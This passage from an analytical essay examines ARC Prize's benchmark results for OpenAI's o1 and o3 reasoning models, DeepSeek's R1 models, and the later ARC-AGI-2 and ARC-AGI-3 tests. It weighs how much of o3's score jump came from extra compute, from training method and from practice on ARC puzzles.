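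The guess about training matters much more, because the distribution argument depends heavily on how OpenAI trained o1. ARC Prize thought that OpenAI had used synthetic chains of thought that imitate human reasoning, rewarding them through automatic checks in mathematics and programming and through human labels elsewhere. If o1 mostly learned to imitate, "memorize the reasoning" is a fair description. But an automatic check can reward any chain that ends in the right answer, however strange, and a model trained this way might discover methods that nobody had shown it. ARC Prize admitted that it did not know how OpenAI chose which chains to train on.

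### The forecasts

ARC Prize attached no dates or probabilities to its predictions, so they need to be somewhat more precise before anyone can check them. Greenblatt was more exact in June, giving a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to retrain GPT-4o could beat typical online workers on the public evaluation set for under $100 per puzzle.

| Forecast | A way to check it |
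|---|---|
| Charts of accuracy against test-time compute will become much more common | Do companies and testers regularly publish them? |
| Efficiency will become a focus | Do test results routinely include cost or compute? |
| Research will make search and refinement more efficient | Do new systems match old scores with less computation? |
| Models like o1 will improve on tasks with familiar patterns of reasoning | Do their scores rise on mathematics and programming tests? |
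| They will still struggle where they must invent new reasoning | Do they keep failing unpublished puzzles of new kinds? |
| Beating ARC by generating and testing programs takes over 100 million per puzzle | Does any such system reach 85% with far fewer? |
| AGI needs new ideas | Hard to check without agreeing beforehand on what counts as new |

The forecast about charts had come true by January 2025, when Forethought described accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute as a kind of chart "we've been seeing a lot lately." Its examples include OpenAI's o3 results on ARC and METR's comparison of people and models on machine-learning research, which has the time allowed on the horizontal axis. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

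ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now uses this format too, plotting each system's score against its cost per task and connecting the results for the same model at different levels of reasoning. Cost is an imperfect measure of computation because it also depends on what a company chooses to charge, but it avoids the problem with the running times in the September test. According to ARC Prize, the lines typically level off as thinking time increases.

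## From o1 to o3, and what explains the jump

ARC Prize could test o1-preview at only one setting, but the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, had low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. ARC Prize could therefore measure how thinking longer affected its scores. On 20 December, ARC Prize also published scores for o3-preview, which attempted each puzzle several times. The semi-private results below come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), and the costs are ARC Prize's estimates from January 2025.

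| System | Average tokens per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 35% | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | 75.7% | $20 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 57 million | 87.5% | $3,400 |

In Knoop's December list, o1 scored 32% at high effort, a difference well within the noise of a 100-puzzle test. The more expensive o1 pro scored about 50%.

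A sample is one independent attempt at a puzzle, and every attempt uses the same prompt. As Mitchell understood it in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, OpenAI submitted the most common answer among the samples.

Dollar figures for o3-preview need dates because OpenAI had not set a price for it and ARC Prize used other models' prices instead. ARC Prize started with o1's $60 per million tokens, switched to the much higher o1-pro price in March 2025, and settled on o3-pro's $80 in December 2025. At o3-pro's price, a puzzle costs about $27 with six samples and $4,560 with 1,024. The choice of price also affects whether o3-preview met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. Its six-sample runs on the public and semi-private sets used a total of 144.5 million tokens, which comes to about $8,700 at o1's price and $11,600 at o3-pro's. For comparison, ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it could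 pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

### How much of the jump was extra computation?

One way to judge o3-preview is to ask what o1 might have scored with as many tokens. ARC Prize did not publish such an estimate, but its figures allow a rough one. o1 gained 8.8 points per doubling of tokens between low and high effort, but only 5.3 between medium and high. Going from 22,000 tokens to 335,000 takes log₂(335/22), or 3.93, doublings. Extending o1's curve that far gives

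35 + 3.93 × 5.27 ≈ 56%

with the shallower slope, and

35 + 3.93 × 8.78 ≈ 70%

with the steeper one. o3-preview scored 75.7%. On this reckoning, extra tokens account for somewhere between 21 and 34 points of the 41-point rise.

The next increase in tokens raised the score much less. Going from six samples to 1,024 used 170 times as many tokens and added 12 points, or 1.6 per doubling. Some slowing is inevitable near the top of the scale, and those 12 points halved the number of failures. But the extra tokens also went into more attempts instead of longer ones. Voting among attempts helps only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so a puzzle that o3-preview usually got wrong in the same way would stay wrong however many attempts it made.

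The extrapolation is very rough because it uses three o1 scores from the same 100 puzzles and assumes that their straight-line trend continues far beyond them. If the errors in those scores were independent, the standard error would be about 19 points for the higher prediction and 38 for the lower. The true standard errors are probably smaller because all three runs used the same puzzles, but extra tokens could still explain all of the jump or only a small part of it.

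o3-preview's 335,000 tokens were also six separate chains of about 56,000 each, so they aren't equivalent to one very long chain from o1. Extending o1's curve to 56,000 tokens gives only 42% to 47%, and voting would have to supply the rest. The best available guide to its value is o1 pro, which, according to a SemiAnalysis report that Lambert cites in Interconnects, also picks the most common of several answers. In Knoop's list, o1 pro is about 18 points above o1 at high effort. Adding those 18 points gives 60% to 65%, still at least ten points short of o3-preview's score.

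That suggests o3-preview got more out of each token than o1 did. But Lambert suspected that o3 used a base model two to five times larger than o1's, in which case each token also took more computation to produce.

### Guided search or a better-trained model?

Chollet conjectured that o3 builds a new program for each puzzle, whereas an ordinary language model reapplies one it has memorised. He thought o3 searched through possible chains of thought, each acting as a program written in plain English, while a second model rated how promising each one was. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which searches a tree of possible moves. The search would explain why a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens, since o3 would have to explore many paths and backtrack from the bad ones.

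Chollet said this was speculation. He thought such a system would have two weaknesses compared with the program search he had long recommended. Running a Python program on the worked examples shows whether it works, but another model has to evaluate a plan written in English, and its evaluation may be wrong when the problem is unfamiliar. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought written or labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

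Lambert found a simpler explanation than hidden search for the enormous token count. Dividing 5.7 billion tokens by 100 puzzles and 1,024 samples gives roughly 55,000 tokens per attempt, which a language model can write as a single chain. The six-sample run used almost exactly the same number of tokens per attempt, as one would expect if the 1,024-sample run simply repeated the same process more times. On the public set, however, attempts averaged 46,000 tokens with six samples and 23,000 with 1,024, and ARC Prize did not explain the difference.

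Lambert therefore thought o3 was most likely a scaled-up o1, with the same design and training method but more reinforcement learning and perhaps the bigger base model. OpenAI had announced o3 only three months after o1-preview, which left little time for a new architecture. He also reported that OpenAI employees described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. Their account deserves more weight than Chollet's because they were in a position to know, while he was guessing from outside the company. However, OpenAI published too little for anyone else to check it. Mitchell wrote at the time that she was not sure whether Lambert or Chollet was right.

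In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, which gave a more open example of what reinforcement learning could do. DeepSeek trained R1 with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. It trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero still scored 71% on AIME, compared with about 40% for the base model and 76% for R1. On the semi-private ARC puzzles, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, a negligible difference. Neither model used search.

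Knoop, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, thought R1-Zero was more important than R1. He concluded that models don't need human examples to reason accurately in fields where a computer can check the answers, and that R1-Zero had developed its own internal language for reasoning. He still thought human examples were necessary to extend that skill to more subjects, although R1's tiny lead over R1-Zero on ARC doesn't support this.

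This undercuts ARC Prize's September guess about how models like o1 learn. R1-Zero improved greatly without being given chains of thought to copy, so "memorize the reasoning" is at best an incomplete description of its training. However, its base model's training data already included a vast amount of human reasoning. R1-Zero also scored far below o3-preview on ARC. It shows that reinforcement learning without search can produce a model roughly comparable to o1 at low effort, but reaching o3-preview's 75.7% required something more.

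### Practice on ARC puzzles

Part of the jump from o1 to o3 may have come from training on ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles. OpenAI shared no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it published the scores.

ARC Prize permits training on these puzzles, and doing so could not have given o3-preview the answers to the semi-private ones, which follow different rules. But training on 300 ARC puzzles may teach a model what sorts of rules their author tends to invent, and the results of the 2024 contest suggest that this helps a lot. The winning team scored 53.5% on the private set with Kaggle's limited hardware. According to Mitchell, contestants got such results by making extra ARC puzzles to train their language models on, and by fine-tuning at test time on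 variations of each puzzle. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of the contest's cheap entries could reach 81% on the private set, a score between o3-preview's two scores on the semi-private set.

Mitchell was impressed by these results but also a little disappointed. The contest winners had relied on extensive practice, extra examples and a lot of computation, none of which ARC was supposed to require. o3-preview's 1,024 samples also took a lot of computation, and she wanted to know how well it would have done without the 300 training puzzles.

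She also questioned whether a correct answer shows that a model has grasped the idea behind a puzzle. Her example was a DeepMind network that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned what to do for particular arrangements of pixels, without any general notion of a paddle or a ball. A high score on 100 puzzles in the familiar format can't show whether o3 had the same weakness. She suggested testing it on variations of puzzles it had solved, and on the same concepts outside ARC.

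### What the released o3 adds

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from o3-preview. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, although ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) considers some indirect exposure likely. The released model also had less computation available, could take images as input, and had extra training for use as a chatbot.

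It scored 41% on the semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize received no answer for seven puzzles at medium effort and counted them as failures, so that score could have been as high as 60%. At high effort, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score because the answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first.

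At medium effort, the released o3 beat o1's best score by 18 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. OpenAI had evidently made a substantially better model without deliberately training it on ARC, which fits Lambert's explanation well. ARC Prize was puzzled because models that write a single chain of thought had mostly scored no higher than about 30%, and it wondered whether OpenAI was using some improved form of sampling.

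The released o3 at medium effort still scored 23 points below o3-preview with six samples. Less computation, no direct training on ARC, and the chatbot training could each explain part of the gap, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. Isolating the effect of ARC training would require testing a version of o3-preview that wasn't trained on the 300 puzzles, using the same number of samples.

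ARC Prize also found that the released o3 consistently used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort on puzzles it solved at both settings. Wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones. Token counts therefore need careful interpretation, because a model's average can rise a good deal when it rechecks easy puzzles or works at length on hard ones without solving them.

The most likely explanation for the jump is that OpenAI trained o3 further than o1, by much the same method, and let it use far more computation per puzzle. Training on ARC puzzles probably helped too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

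### ARC Prize changes its mind

In September, ARC Prize described o1 as "not a departure" from the usual approach of fitting a curve to training data. By 6 December, when ARC Prize (2024) announced its contest winners, Knoop was describing o1 as a system "moving beyond pure deep learning" by using ideas from program search. He called it the biggest leap in generalisation in any commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019 and said that progress toward AGI was no longer stalled. OpenAI had released the full o1 since September, but o1-preview's ARC score had not changed.

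Knoop still thought new ideas were needed. He argued that ARC remaining unsolved after five months of intense scrutiny, with a million dollars in prizes, was strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist." Two weeks later, ARC Prize published o3-preview's scores. o3-preview could not have won the prize because it ran on OpenAI's servers and its code was secret, but its scores showed that the contest had been a poor guide to what a large company could do in private.

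Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it fixed the basic limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know to solve new problems. He did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In January, Knoop went further than he had in early December and called o3 the first practical, general example of a computer adapting to unfamiliar problems.

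Chollet also concluded, in line with his earlier views, that "architecture is everything," because no amount of extra computation would have got these results out of GPT-4. He was probably right that making GPT-4 larger would not have been enough. But if Lambert is right, the architecture hardly changed between o1 and o3, and the new idea was to train a language model on its own chains of thought by reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already announced that idea when ARC Prize tested o1-preview in September. ARC Prize would then haveused the word breakthrough for a method that it had called no departure a few months earlier, after the score rose from 18% to 75.7%.

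### Newer puzzles and the question of familiarity

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The first results seemed to strengthen its argument that these models struggle with unfamiliar problems. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle, but the released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6%, and a system that added software around a model scored 54%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) granted that such models could now adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks, but argued that they reason well only in domains they already know a lot about, a limit people do not have. They suspected that models were doing well partly because the private puzzles resemble the public ones. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly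 matched digits to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues could not say how much that had raised its score or whether Google had intended it.

ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games were a harder test, and every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, according to The Decoder. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with the harness that preserves reasoning and 70.3% with the standard one. He also reports that in the contest results of 4 December, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% a year earlier. ARC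 Prize again required contest entries to run offline, without commercial models. The unfamiliar format of ARC-AGI-3 had therefore held the best models back for only about six months. Companies may have trained on the public games in that time, so familiarity could account for much of the improvement, but models still had to work out the rules and goals of the hidden games for themselves. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient at this even after models could finish the games, yet in September GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.
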